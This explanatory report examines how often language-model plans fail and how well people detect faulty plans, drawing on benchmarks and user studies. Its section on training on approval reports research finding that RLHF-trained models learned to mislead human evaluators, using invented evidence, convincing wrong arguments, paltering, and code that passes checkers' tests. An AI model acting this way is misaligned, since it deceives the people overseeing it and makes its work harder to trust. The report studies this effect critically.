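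Quantities cause a different problem, because a plan can list the right actions in the right order and still require too much time, strength or water. Moving a full 200-litre water butt across the garden takes one line of text, but the water alone weighs 200 kilograms. Or take a plan for a November walk of 20 kilometres with 1,200 metres of climbing, starting at noon. Naismith's rule, an old rule of thumb among hill walkers, allows an hour for every 5 kilometres and another for every 600 metres of ascent:

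20/5 + 1,200/600 = 4 + 2 = 6 hours

The rule doesn't include rests, so the party would finish after six in the evening, well after dark in Britain. An experienced walker would probably notice this from the distance and the climb, but someone who has never walked in the hills might see only a list of attractive places. The household experiments did not test whether people notice that a day is too short or a load too heavy.

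A verifier can miss the same problem, because the states defined earlier contain no hours or kilograms. Planning researchers have formalisms for time and numbers, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test them, and call extending their work to such problems an open challenge. We therefore can't tell from their result how well the models they tested would plan the walk.

### The Clever Hans effect

People who know a subject well often report that a language model produced a good plan after a few rounds of questions. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, warns that they may have done much of the planning themselves. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to small, unintended movements by people who knew the answer, and usually failed when the questioner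 did not know it.

A person checking a plan can steer the model to a correct one. Suppose an engineer reads "pick up mug, open fridge, put mug in" and asks, "Are you sure about step 2?" The model swaps the first two steps, and the engineer is impressed that it corrected itself. But the question revealed where the mistake was. The engineer also decided when to stop asking, which required knowing that the second plan was right. Kambhampati says the credit or blame for the result belongs to the person, even if they did not mean to steer the model.

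Knowing when to stop can make a large difference even without hints. Suppose a model's plans are valid with probability p, each new attempt is independent of the last, and an expert who never misjudges a plan rejects every invalid one and asks again. The probability of getting a valid plan within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-4 succeeds at stacking blocks roughly 30 percent of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one plan is valid is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. An expert can pick out the valid plan, but a user who can't tell valid plans from invalid ones still has only a 30 percent chance of choosing one that works. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat its mistake, so 83 percent is probably too high. The expert still has an advantage as long as they can recognize a valid plan when it appears.

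An expert's good experience with a model is therefore weak evidence that a non-expert will get good results from it. The non-expert can also ask "Are you sure?", but doesn't know which step to question, and may lead the model to abandon a correct plan.

Some steering requires no expertise in the task. A homeowner who replies that there is no vacuum cleaner gives the model a fact it lacked, which may improve the next plan. This works only for facts the homeowner knows and realizes are relevant. The Clever Hans effect also doesn't explain Corrêa and colleagues' results, because nobody corrected the models between the problem and the answer.

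### Training on approval

People's judgments also affect the plans that models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward answers that look right but are wrong.

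Suppose a share c of a model's answers is correct, and people approve correct answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. The overall approval rate is

A = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers correct, but also by making reviewers more likely to approve incorrect ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and reviewers approve 80 percent of those. If the share of incorrect answers they approve rises from 40 to 60 percent, overall approval rises from 60 to 70 percent, although the share of correct answers hasn't changed.

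Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in tasks other than planning, using two small models that are now obsolete. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either ratings of similar arguments or general preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train the programming model the same way. Because they had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

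For each dataset, they then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody in either group knew which version of the model had produced an output.

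| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed. The people checking the programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they hadn't become careless. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the checkers wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its output was correct, correctness improved and people accepted its mistakes far less often.

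In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of this effect may come from flaws in the set-up. During training, Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The model that supplied the rewards was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good, not for reaching the correct answer. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

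Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the study with people, so they have not shown that the new model's remaining mistakes were easier to spot. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

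In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting inputs is common in training software. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this, but they do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

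The disputed condition, in which the reward model can't see the passage, may be fairly realistic for plans. A rater who scores a plan for a home they have never seen similarly lacks the information to check it, so they can reward the plan for sounding suitable without knowing whether the sofa fits through the door. The new experiment suggests that training on approval can improve correctness when both the model and its judge have the information they need. Neither group tested plans, so we can only guess how far these results apply to them.

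A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar pattern in the language that models use. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the same training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. The experiment measured misleading language rather than people's mistakes, so it supports Wen and colleagues' explanation but doesn't confirm their figures.

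## How often language models' plans fail, and in what ways

A reader's blind spots matter more when more of the plans they check are faulty. Someone who approves every plan will be wrong 1% of the time if 99 plans in 100 are valid, but two-thirds of the time if only one in three is. The share of a planner's plans that are valid before anyone checks them is its base rate. For language models, this rate varies with the task and the model, and figures from 2023 don't show how often current models produce valid plans.

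### Stacking blocks in 2023

The best-known early figures are GPT-4's scores on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle mentioned earlier, in which one hand moves blocks one at a time until they form a required stack. Valmeekam and colleagues used only three to five blocks per problem. GPT-4 solved 34 percent, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved 6 percent. Disguising the names in the problems cut GPT-4's score to almost zero, and random strings lowered it more than misleading words did. On a second puzzle, delivering packages by truck and plane, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems.

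People found the blocks much easier. Fifty participants tried one problem each, and 39 wrote a valid plan. The other 11 plans all failed by breaking a rule partway through, rather than by running to the end and missing the goal.

GPT-4's failures were more varied. Valmeekam and colleagues showed this by marking its plans again under looser rules, a technique called relaxation. One version ignores deletions, so a fact that has become true stays true, and the next state is simply

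s′ = s ∪ Add(a)

Another version ignores preconditions, so the robot's hand can take any action at any time. The failing mug plan from earlier passes under both versions. When deletions are ignored, the robot's hand still counts as empty after it picks up the mug, so the robot can open the fridge. When preconditions are ignored, the robot can open the fridge even with a full hand.

Even when the test ignored both, about 39 percent of GPT-4's plans failed. Under those rules, a plan can fail only if part of the goal was false at the start and no step makes it true. In Blocksworld, the only way to get the orange block onto the blue one is to stack it there. The failed plans, apart from any answers that a program could not read as plans, had therefore left out a step that follows directly from the goal. A reader could catch that by comparing the goal with the list of steps, without tracking the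 state.

The other 61 percent or so contained every stacking step the goal required. With every prompt wording, at most about 36 percent of plans were valid under the full rules. At least a quarter of the plans therefore had the right stacking steps but violated a precondition or undid earlier steps. A reader has to track how each step changes the state to catch these errors.

### Formal puzzles today

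PlanBench, the benchmark that grew out of this work, has Blocksworld problems that need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, along with seven other kinds of puzzle. Of their 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, or 68 percent, with one attempt per problem and no software tools. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans are close to the shortest possible, and that it still does well when the names are disguised.

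The 68 percent is an average over very different puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate, and 44 of 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies. It solved only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers and 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them. Each set ranges from small problems to very large ones, so someone with a small problem would probably see a lower failure rate than average.

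*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, still describes the best models as limited at long plans and behind existing planners. It cites earlier work for this and doesn't report a new test. The claim that models are behind is out of date for the total number of problems solved, but holds for some puzzles. The best classical planner beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on four of the eight, including the rovers and Sokoban.

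Classical planners also have an advantage that the totals don't show, which is that they return no plan when they fail, so the user knows they have failed. A language model can fail and still return what looks like a finished plan, and some of Gemini's 115 failures may have been of this kind.

Most people write their requests in ordinary language rather than as formal rules. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such requests, though the tasks involved software tools rather than physical objects. GPT-5 wrote a complete and correct plan for 74.5 percent of 1,109 tasks, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so for 19.5 percent. Another language model graded the plans, so these figures are less certain than a verifier's.

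Sun and colleagues also set 400 tasks that had no solution, which the models should have refused. When the request lacked necessary information, GPT-5 refused 40 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19 percent. The sofa's owner similarly never mentioned the width of the bedroom door, and no plan will work if the sofa can't fit through it. Newer models have since replaced both, but newer models are not always better at refusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 65 percent of the requests with missing information, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, refused 43 percent.

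### Simulated homes and real robots

Robot benchmarks test whether a system can both plan and complete a task. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long household routines, such as setting up a desk with a laptop, a coffee and a lit lamp. *RMMBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has models choose a robot's actions and mark the objects to grasp in camera images. *LADDER* (2026) measures how success changes as the number of objects a robot must place rises from one to ten. The strongest model in these tests is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

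| Source | Setting | Task | Planner | Whole tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, May 2026 | Simulated homes | Routines averaging nine goals | GPT-5 | 16.0 |
| | | The same routines | Person with keyboard and mouse | 66.7 |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Simulation | Short handling tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 88.9 |
| | | Long handling tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 58.7 |
| | | Long handling tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 42.9 |
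| *LADDER*, October 2026 | Simulation | Placing up to ten objects | GPT-6 Astra | About 62 |
| | Real robot arms | Placing two or more objects | Language model directing a learned control program | 31.0 to 58.3 |

None of these figures shows how often the plans themselves are at fault, because a valid plan still fails if the robot drops the mug. *LADDER* also tested some abilities separately. Without a robot, the models split instructions into the right steps up to 93.1 percent of the time, but they kept track of changes in the scene at most 70.8 percent of the time. The learned control program placed a single object correctly in 85.4 percent of simulated attempts, so it could make a good plan fail at any step. In *WatchAct* (2026), robots given a correct plan from the start still failed at long tasks. One picked up the cola as instructed but could not pour it.

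*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found a similar gap when GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly. The model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at tasks that mainly required understanding the instruction, and in 33 percent of attempts at tasks that required many steps. The two groups contain different tasks, so these rates don't compare the two abilities in isolation.

Planning still causes a good share of the failures. Zhu and colleagues had a language model classify the failures, and it attributed 27.7 percent to planning, 26.0 percent to perception or memory and 46.3 percent to execution. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, the same system completed 80.0 percent of 60 runs with OpenAI's o3 and 5.0 percent with the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 failed mainly at planning, because its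 actions did not follow logically or their details were inconsistent. It may have been a poor fit for this system, but a user can't assume that a newer model's plans will succeed more often.

In *Tether* (2026), where a robot practises with objects largely unattended, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 planned correctly 95.2 percent of the time. Together with the 93.1 percent from *LADDER*, this suggests that current models can get more than nine in ten short, simple plans right on some narrow tasks. None of these benchmarks covers a boiler repair or a day's climbing, so the share of such plans that models get right is unknown.

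The robot scores also come from systems that can respond to what happens. In *LADDER*, GPT-6 Astra chose one action at a time, each after seeing a new camera image. It never wrote a full plan, so its 62 percent score may not carry over to plans that people approve in advance.

### Missing, extra and misordered steps

An invalid plan may lack a necessary step, include an unnecessary one, or have the right steps in the wrong order. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is meant to make tea by heating water, getting a cup ready, pouring the tea, adding sugar, stirring, pouring again and serving. The second pour is unnecessary, and the plan has no step for putting tea in the water.

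They counted such errors in plans that five language models wrote for 71 of the VirtualHome tasks from the earlier study. The average plan was missing about 10 actions and had 7 to 10 extra ones, along with 14 to 18 ordering errors. These models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, so the counts do not apply to current chatbots.

The way they counted is a further problem. Grigorev and colleagues compared each plan P with a single reference plan R:

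missing = |R ∖ P|

extra = |P ∖ R|

For errors of order, they counted the positions at which the two plans differ, and added one for each step by which P was longer than R. This penalizes any plan that reaches the goal in another way. Take the working mug plan, "open fridge, pick up mug, put mug in", as the reference:

| Plan | Works? | Missing | Extra | Errors of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up mug, open fridge, put mug in | No | 0 | 0 | 2 |
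| Switch on light, open fridge, pick up mug, put mug in | Yes | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The plan that works is counted as having more errors than the one that fails, because switching on the light moves every later step down by one place. The counts of missing steps are also suspicious, because all five models lacked almost the same number, between 10.21 and 10.29, and the figure was still 10.17 after Claude corrected the plans. Probably few steps matched the wording of the reference plan to begin with. The three types are useful for naming errors, but the study is poor evidence of how common each one is.

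A plan can also have the right kinds of steps in the right order but apply them to the wrong things. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) counts a service robot's plan as a failure if it uses a function the robot doesn't have or invents a detail, such as a room or an object. A homeowner would probably notice a step that involves fetching something from a cellar the house doesn't have, but they are less likely to know which functions the robot has.

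Impossible quantities need a separate category. In the travel planner that Daneshi and colleagues built, an AI agent can complete a booking and still break the schedule, such as by ordering a taxi for an hour before the flight lands. They call this temporal infeasibility and treat it as more serious than a failed booking, which the agent can retry. Grigorev's counts could leave out this error, because no step is missing, unnecessary or out of order. The November walk that ends after dark has the same kind of fault.

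### Why length matters

Even a planner that rarely makes a mistake will often make one somewhere in a long plan. Suppose each step is right with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that a plan of n steps has no error is

qⁿ

If each step has a 98 percent chance of being right (q = 0.98), a plan of 20 steps (n = 20) has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, chance of being free of errors. The chance would be about 90 percent for 5 steps and 36 percent for 50. For 95 percent of 20-step plans to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, fewer than 2 in 100 plans of 200 steps would be free of errors, so the 200-step plans in Corrêa and colleagues' tests show how reliable the best models can be on a formal puzzle.

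Real steps are not independent, so plans can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. One system in *LADDER* planned the steps, checked a camera image after each attempt and retried any step that had failed. It succeeded 80.2 percent of the time with one object, 58.4 percent with two and 8.3 percent with five. Independent steps would have given 64 percent with two objects and 33 percent with five. One reason a robot can do worse than predicted is that it can undo its own earlier work, for example by knocking an object off a plate while reaching for the next one.

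Zhu and colleagues' results differ from the formula in the other direction. GPT-5 met 59 percent of the conditions in their household routines. If each routine had nine independent conditions, GPT-5 would complete about 1 percent of the routines (0.59⁹), but it completed 16 percent. Some routines were probably much easier than others, so the conditions it met were concentrated in the easier ones.

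An error does not always ruin a plan. An unnecessary trip to the light switch wastes only a few seconds. The 67 percent figure covers only plans without any error, so the share of plans that work may be higher. Still, a person who approves a 20-step plan all at once relies on every step that matters being right. Approving one step at a time lets them see how each step turned out before agreeing to the next.

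### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

As models improve, their obvious mistakes may disappear first, leaving errors that people find harder to notice. No study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence is from Sun and colleagues, who recorded the types of error in each model's complete plans. A plan could have several errors, so the columns need not add up to the share of plans that failed.

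| Error | Plans by GPT-4o (%) | Plans by GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the goal | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Leaves out part of the task | 33.5 | 2.9 |
| Breaks a stated instruction or constraint | 43.7 | 16.4 |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | 36.4 | 6.3 |
| Misuses a tool | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| Invents facts or results | 9.3 | 3.8 |

Every type of error became rarer. Unfinished plans almost disappeared, while broken constraints increased their share of recorded errors from under a third to about half. This change could make checking harder or easier. Lay readers have a fair chance of noticing that a plan leaves out part of what they asked for, so the remaining errors may be harder to see. But readers can also catch a broken constraint by going through the request line by line, if someone wrote the constraint down.

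Whether a checker catches an error may depend more on the distance between related steps than on the type of error. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues had language models look for mistakes in 1,408 actions from household tasks. The errors the models missed often depended on steps far apart, such as picking up an object long before using it. If people have the same difficulty, a better planner could make checking harder for them by writing longer plans, which have many more pairs of steps to compare.

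To find out, researchers could show people only invalid plans, some from an older model and some from a newer one, and compare how often people approve each model's plans. The plans would have to cover the same tasks and be about the same length. Otherwise, people might miss more of the newer model's errors only because it attempted something harder.

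## Experiments in which people checked plans with the rules in front of them

The people who rated the VirtualHome plans never saw the homes, so they could not have known whether a plan would run. In three later sets of experiments, researchers gave participants the task and its rules, so with enough care they could in principle work out whether a plan was sound. By rough estimates, participants still approved between a tenth and almost nine-tenths of the faulty plans, depending on the experiment.

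### Stacking blocks with a suggestion

In a Blocksworld experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, 50 people practised on an example and then worked without help. Thirty-nine wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, though nobody had asked for that.

In a second experiment, 49 people worked alone and 48 received a plan written by GPT-4, which they could use, change or ignore. The instructions recommended pen and paper and warned that the AI can make mistakes. Everyone started with a 50-cent bonus, which rose by a dollar for a valid plan and fell to zero for an invalid one.

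| Group | Valid plans | Broke a rule partway | Ran but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, alone (50 people) | 39 | 11 | 0 |
| Second experiment, alone (49) | 39 | 10 | 0 |
| Second experiment, with GPT-4's plan (48) | 33 | 14 | 1 |

In the second experiment, 80 percent succeeded alone and 69 percent with a suggestion. The differences in success, time and reported effort were not statistically significant. But the groups were small, and a rough 95 percent interval for the effect of suggestions on the success rate runs from 28 percentage points worse to 6 better, so the experiment can't rule out harm.

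Three of the 48 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how many received a wrong one, so the rate of false acceptance can only be estimated. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems in the set, so if the suggestions were typical, about 32 were wrong and people accepted 9 percent of them. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 25 percent.

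In an earlier version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues describe a smaller experiment with suggestions from a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. Of the people working alone, 17 of 23 succeeded (74 percent), compared with 18 of 22 who had a suggestion (82 percent). The group with suggestions did slightly better even though the model was far weaker than GPT-4, so I would not read much into the direction of either result.

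Four of the 22 thought the suggestion was correct, and two of them submitted it as their plan. The paper doesn't report whether the four were right. The model had solved only 41 of 600 problems, so 22 random suggestions would include one or two valid plans on average, and would include four or more only about 6 percent of the time, so at least one of the four was probably mistaken. Valmeekam and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice too readily.

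People also overlooked mistakes in their own plans. Of the 122 people who worked alone across both versions, 27 (22 percent) submitted an invalid plan that they presumably thought was right. They had money at stake and only three to five blocks to keep track of.

Of the 36 invalid plans in the table, 35 broke a rule partway and one ran to the end without reaching the goal. People could see the goal on the page the whole time, but they had to work out whether the hand was empty at step 5. This fits the argument that people notice a missing part of a plan more easily than a conflict between its steps, and it is stronger evidence than the example of disappointed travel guide buyers. The evidence is still indirect, because most of these people were writing plans rather than reading someone else's.

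The low rate of false acceptance may be largely due to the task. Participants had to produce a valid plan, so many of them probably solved the problem themselves and could compare their answer with GPT-4's. Many of GPT-4's wrong plans also never stacked the block that the goal named, which is easy to spot. Someone who asks a chatbot how to repair a boiler usually can't write their own plan to compare with the chatbot's.

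### A robot with two grippers

Participants had to give a verdict on a finished plan when Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared a language model with a classical planner. The plans were for a robot that carries balls between rooms and has two grippers, each of which holds one ball. One plan in the paper's appendix starts with the robot in room 1 and has to bring balls 2 and 3 to room 2 and ball 4 to room 4:

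| Step | Action | Left gripper afterwards | Right gripper afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up ball 3 in room 1 | ball 3 | empty |
| 2 | Move to room 2 | ball 3 | empty |
| 3 | Pick up ball 4 | ball 3 | ball 4 |
| 4 | Put down ball 3 | empty | ball 4 |
| 5 | Move to room 3 | empty | ball 4 |
| 6 | Pick up ball 2 | ball 2 | ball 4 |
| 7 | Move to room 2 | ball 2 | ball 4 |
| 8 | Put down ball 2 | empty | ball 4 |
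| 9 | Move to room 4 | empty | ball 4 |
| 10 | Put down ball 4 | empty | empty |

The plan is valid. A checker has to work out the last two columns, which are not part of the plan. Without step 4, the plan would read almost the same but fail at step 6, because both grippers would be full.

Thirty people each judged eight plans, two from each of four planners with neutral names such as "Planner A". One was the classical planner, whose plans were always correct. The other three showed plans by GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for one of each planner's two plans to be incorrect. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

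| Planner | Valid plans shown | Told the outcome before deciding? | Correct verdicts (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 2 of 2 | No | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 2 | No | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 1 of 2 | Yes | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o after a revision | 1 of 2 | No | 1.38 |

Someone who accepted every plan would score 1 on GPT-4o's plans and a perfect 2 on the classical planner's, so a score of 1.52 on GPT-4o's plans is only about halfway between approving everything and never making a mistake. Chen and colleagues take the higher score on the classical planner's plans as tentative evidence that people judge better when a planner is more often correct. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.071), and I don't think even a larger difference would show this, since accepting every plan earns full marks when every plan is valid.

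The score for GPT-4o's plans also mixes two kinds of mistake. If f is the share of invalid plans that people accepted and r is the share of valid plans that they rejected, then, with half the plans invalid,

(f + r) / 2 = 0.24

because 24 percent of the verdicts were wrong. The rate of false acceptance, f, was therefore at most 48 percent. With the classical planner, every mistake was the rejection of a valid plan, and people made that mistake 12 percent of the time. If they rejected GPT-4o's valid plans equally often, they accepted 36 percent of its invalid ones. This is a guess. People trusted GPT-4o less, so they may have rejected more of its valid plans, which would make f lower.

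Explanations raised the score from 1.52 to 1.76, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.020). But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and all of them were accurate. An explanation of a wrong plan named the action that broke a rule or the ball that ended up in the wrong room. Participants who got explanations also decided after learning whether the plan was right, so they didn't need to check it themselves. Those who saw GPT-4o's plans without explanations decided before learning this.

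The result shows that people mostly follow a correct verdict when they get one. But 12 percent of their decisions went against it, so some of the mistakes in the other conditions may come from carelessness or confusion about the question. A chatbot's explanation of its own plan differs from such a verdict because the model that made the mistake also writes the explanation. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this kind of explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

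To revise a plan, participants chose one of two highlighted lines, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. They then judged the new plan without being told whether it was right. Their average score of 1.38 was lower than for unrevised plans, but not significantly (p = 0.285). The published averages match 29 participants rather than 30, which gives 40 correct verdicts out of 58 for revised plans and 44 out of 58 for unrevised ones.

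Trust moved slightly in the other direction. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 4.45 after a revision and 3.85 at the same point for GPT-4o's unrevised plans, though the difference was again not significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assume a revision fixes the problem and then read the new plan less critically. That is plausible, but the difference could also have a simpler explanation. People who gave the 3.85 rating had just been told whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong, while those who rated a revised plan had not been told.

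Participants did notice some difference in the quality of the plans. Before they heard whether a plan was correct, they rated their trust in the classical planner at 5.68 on average and in GPT-4o at 3.97. But these averages include the second plan of each pair, which participants rated after learning whether the first was correct.

### Everyday tasks

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to how people use AI assistants. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant on six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. GPT-3.5 wrote each plan as a numbered list of main steps with smaller steps under them. It then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment in a simulated bank.

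The participants formed four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could change neither the plan nor its execution. A second could correct the assistant's actions one by one, a third could edit the plan before it ran, and the fourth could do both. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole task with all the necessary details. Before any editing, three plans were perfect and three were flawed.

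The currency plan was flawed because it put two transactions, buying euros and then selling dollars, under a single main step. The user wanted both, but each main step becomes one action, so the assistant made only the first. A tutorial had explained this rule to the participants. The credit card plan was simply missing a step. The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for finding the card they belonged to.

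All participants then answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues report how often this answer matched the plan's grade. Everyone in the group that could not change anything had the same plan, so the share who said yes can be calculated from that figure.

| Task | Grade of the plan | Trusted the plan (%) | Correct outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
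| Currency | 2 | 89 | 0 |
| Credit card | 3 | 79 | 78 |
| TV repair | 3 | 90 | 44 |
| Alarms | 5 | 94 | 95 |
| Flights | 5 | 87 | 98 |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81 | 6 |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 percent, while the share of correct outcomes ranged from 0 to 98 percent. If we add the second group, which had to take the plans as they were, people trusted flawed plans as often as perfect ones, 87 percent of the time. Their approval was therefore almost no guide to a plan's quality.

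The grades are strict, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The credit card plan led to a correct outcome in 78 percent of cases, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency plan is the clearest example of mistaken trust. It never worked for the 127 people who could not edit it, yet about 84 percent of them trusted it.

Some of them changed their minds later. Among the people who could not change anything, 89 percent trusted the currency plan, but only 52 percent trusted its execution, which contained one transaction when the user had asked for two. Seeing the execution seems to have helped many of them notice a problem they had not seen in the plan, but about half still missed it.

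He and colleagues report that people's trust was better calibrated when the plan was good, with a correlation of 0.72. I think this overstates what people noticed. If nearly everyone trusts every plan, their trust will be right for good plans and wrong for bad ones even if they can't tell them apart. The correlation between a plan's grade and trust itself was only 0.06.

People who knew more about language models rated the assistant as more reliable, but they judged the plans no more accurately. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being plausible, since all six had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

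The experiment can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake, because the three tasks that a pilot group had considered riskiest were also the three with flawed plans. None of the less risky tasks, such as setting an alarm, had a flawed plan, so we don't know whether people would have been more or less wary of one.

### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average the plans got slightly worse, although we might expect people to read a plan more critically if they can change it.

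| Task | Grade, no editing | Grade, with editing | Correct outcomes, no involvement (%) | Execution only (%) | Plan only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
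| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing significantly improved the currency plan and significantly damaged the TV repair, alarm, flight and trip plans. Three of those four had been perfect, so editing could not improve them, but people could have left them alone. People used the button for deleting a step 394 times, more than the buttons for adding a step (183) and splitting a step (126) combined. Deleting a detail that the assistant needed would lower a plan's grade, although the counts don't show which edits did the damage.

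The currency plan only needed its main step split in two, and the tutorial had covered both the rule and the button. Even so, the share of correct outcomes rose only from 0 to between 10 and 13 percent. For the alarms, it fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who could edit the plan but not its execution.

Whether editing pays off depends on how good the plans are to begin with. Suppose a share p of the plans would work if left alone. Editing breaks a working plan with probability h and repairs a faulty one with probability r. It then changes the share of working plans by

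(1 − p)·r − p·h

In the group that could edit only the plan, r was 0.10 on the currency task and h was 0.21 on the alarm task. With those values, editing helps only if fewer than about a third of the plans would have worked unedited. People did less damage to the flight plan, where h was about 0.06, which raises the threshold to about three-fifths. Using the currency task's r for both thresholds favors editing, because editing did not improve outcomes at all for the credit card and TV repair plans in that group.

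Current models get more than nine in ten plans right on some short, simple tasks. If people edited those plans the way He and colleagues' participants edited theirs, they would break more plans than they repaired. They might edit less when there is less to fix, but the participants' edits to perfect plans suggest that people change good plans too.

Correcting the assistant's actions worked better than editing its plan, at least for the trip to Japan. The plan was perfect, but one step required the assistant to choose from several suggested itineraries, and it usually chose one that did not match the request. The outcome was correct 6 percent of the time when people were not involved, and 23 percent of the time when they could step in during execution. This was the only task on which involvement in execution significantly changed the outcome. More than three-quarters of the people who could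 step in still ended up with a wrong outcome, although they could have compared the itinerary with the request.

Being able to edit the plan made people less confident in it, and being able to correct the actions made them less confident in the execution. People who were involved also found the work more demanding. Involvement did not make them more suspicious of the flawed plans in particular, so their trust did not match the quality of the plan any better, and for the alarms the match got slightly worse. Involvement also did not change how much people said they trusted the assistant overall.

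### Perfect plans with wrong results

He and colleagues counted 717 cases in which the final plan was perfect. The outcome was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, GPT-3.5 chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce an action that the system could carry out.

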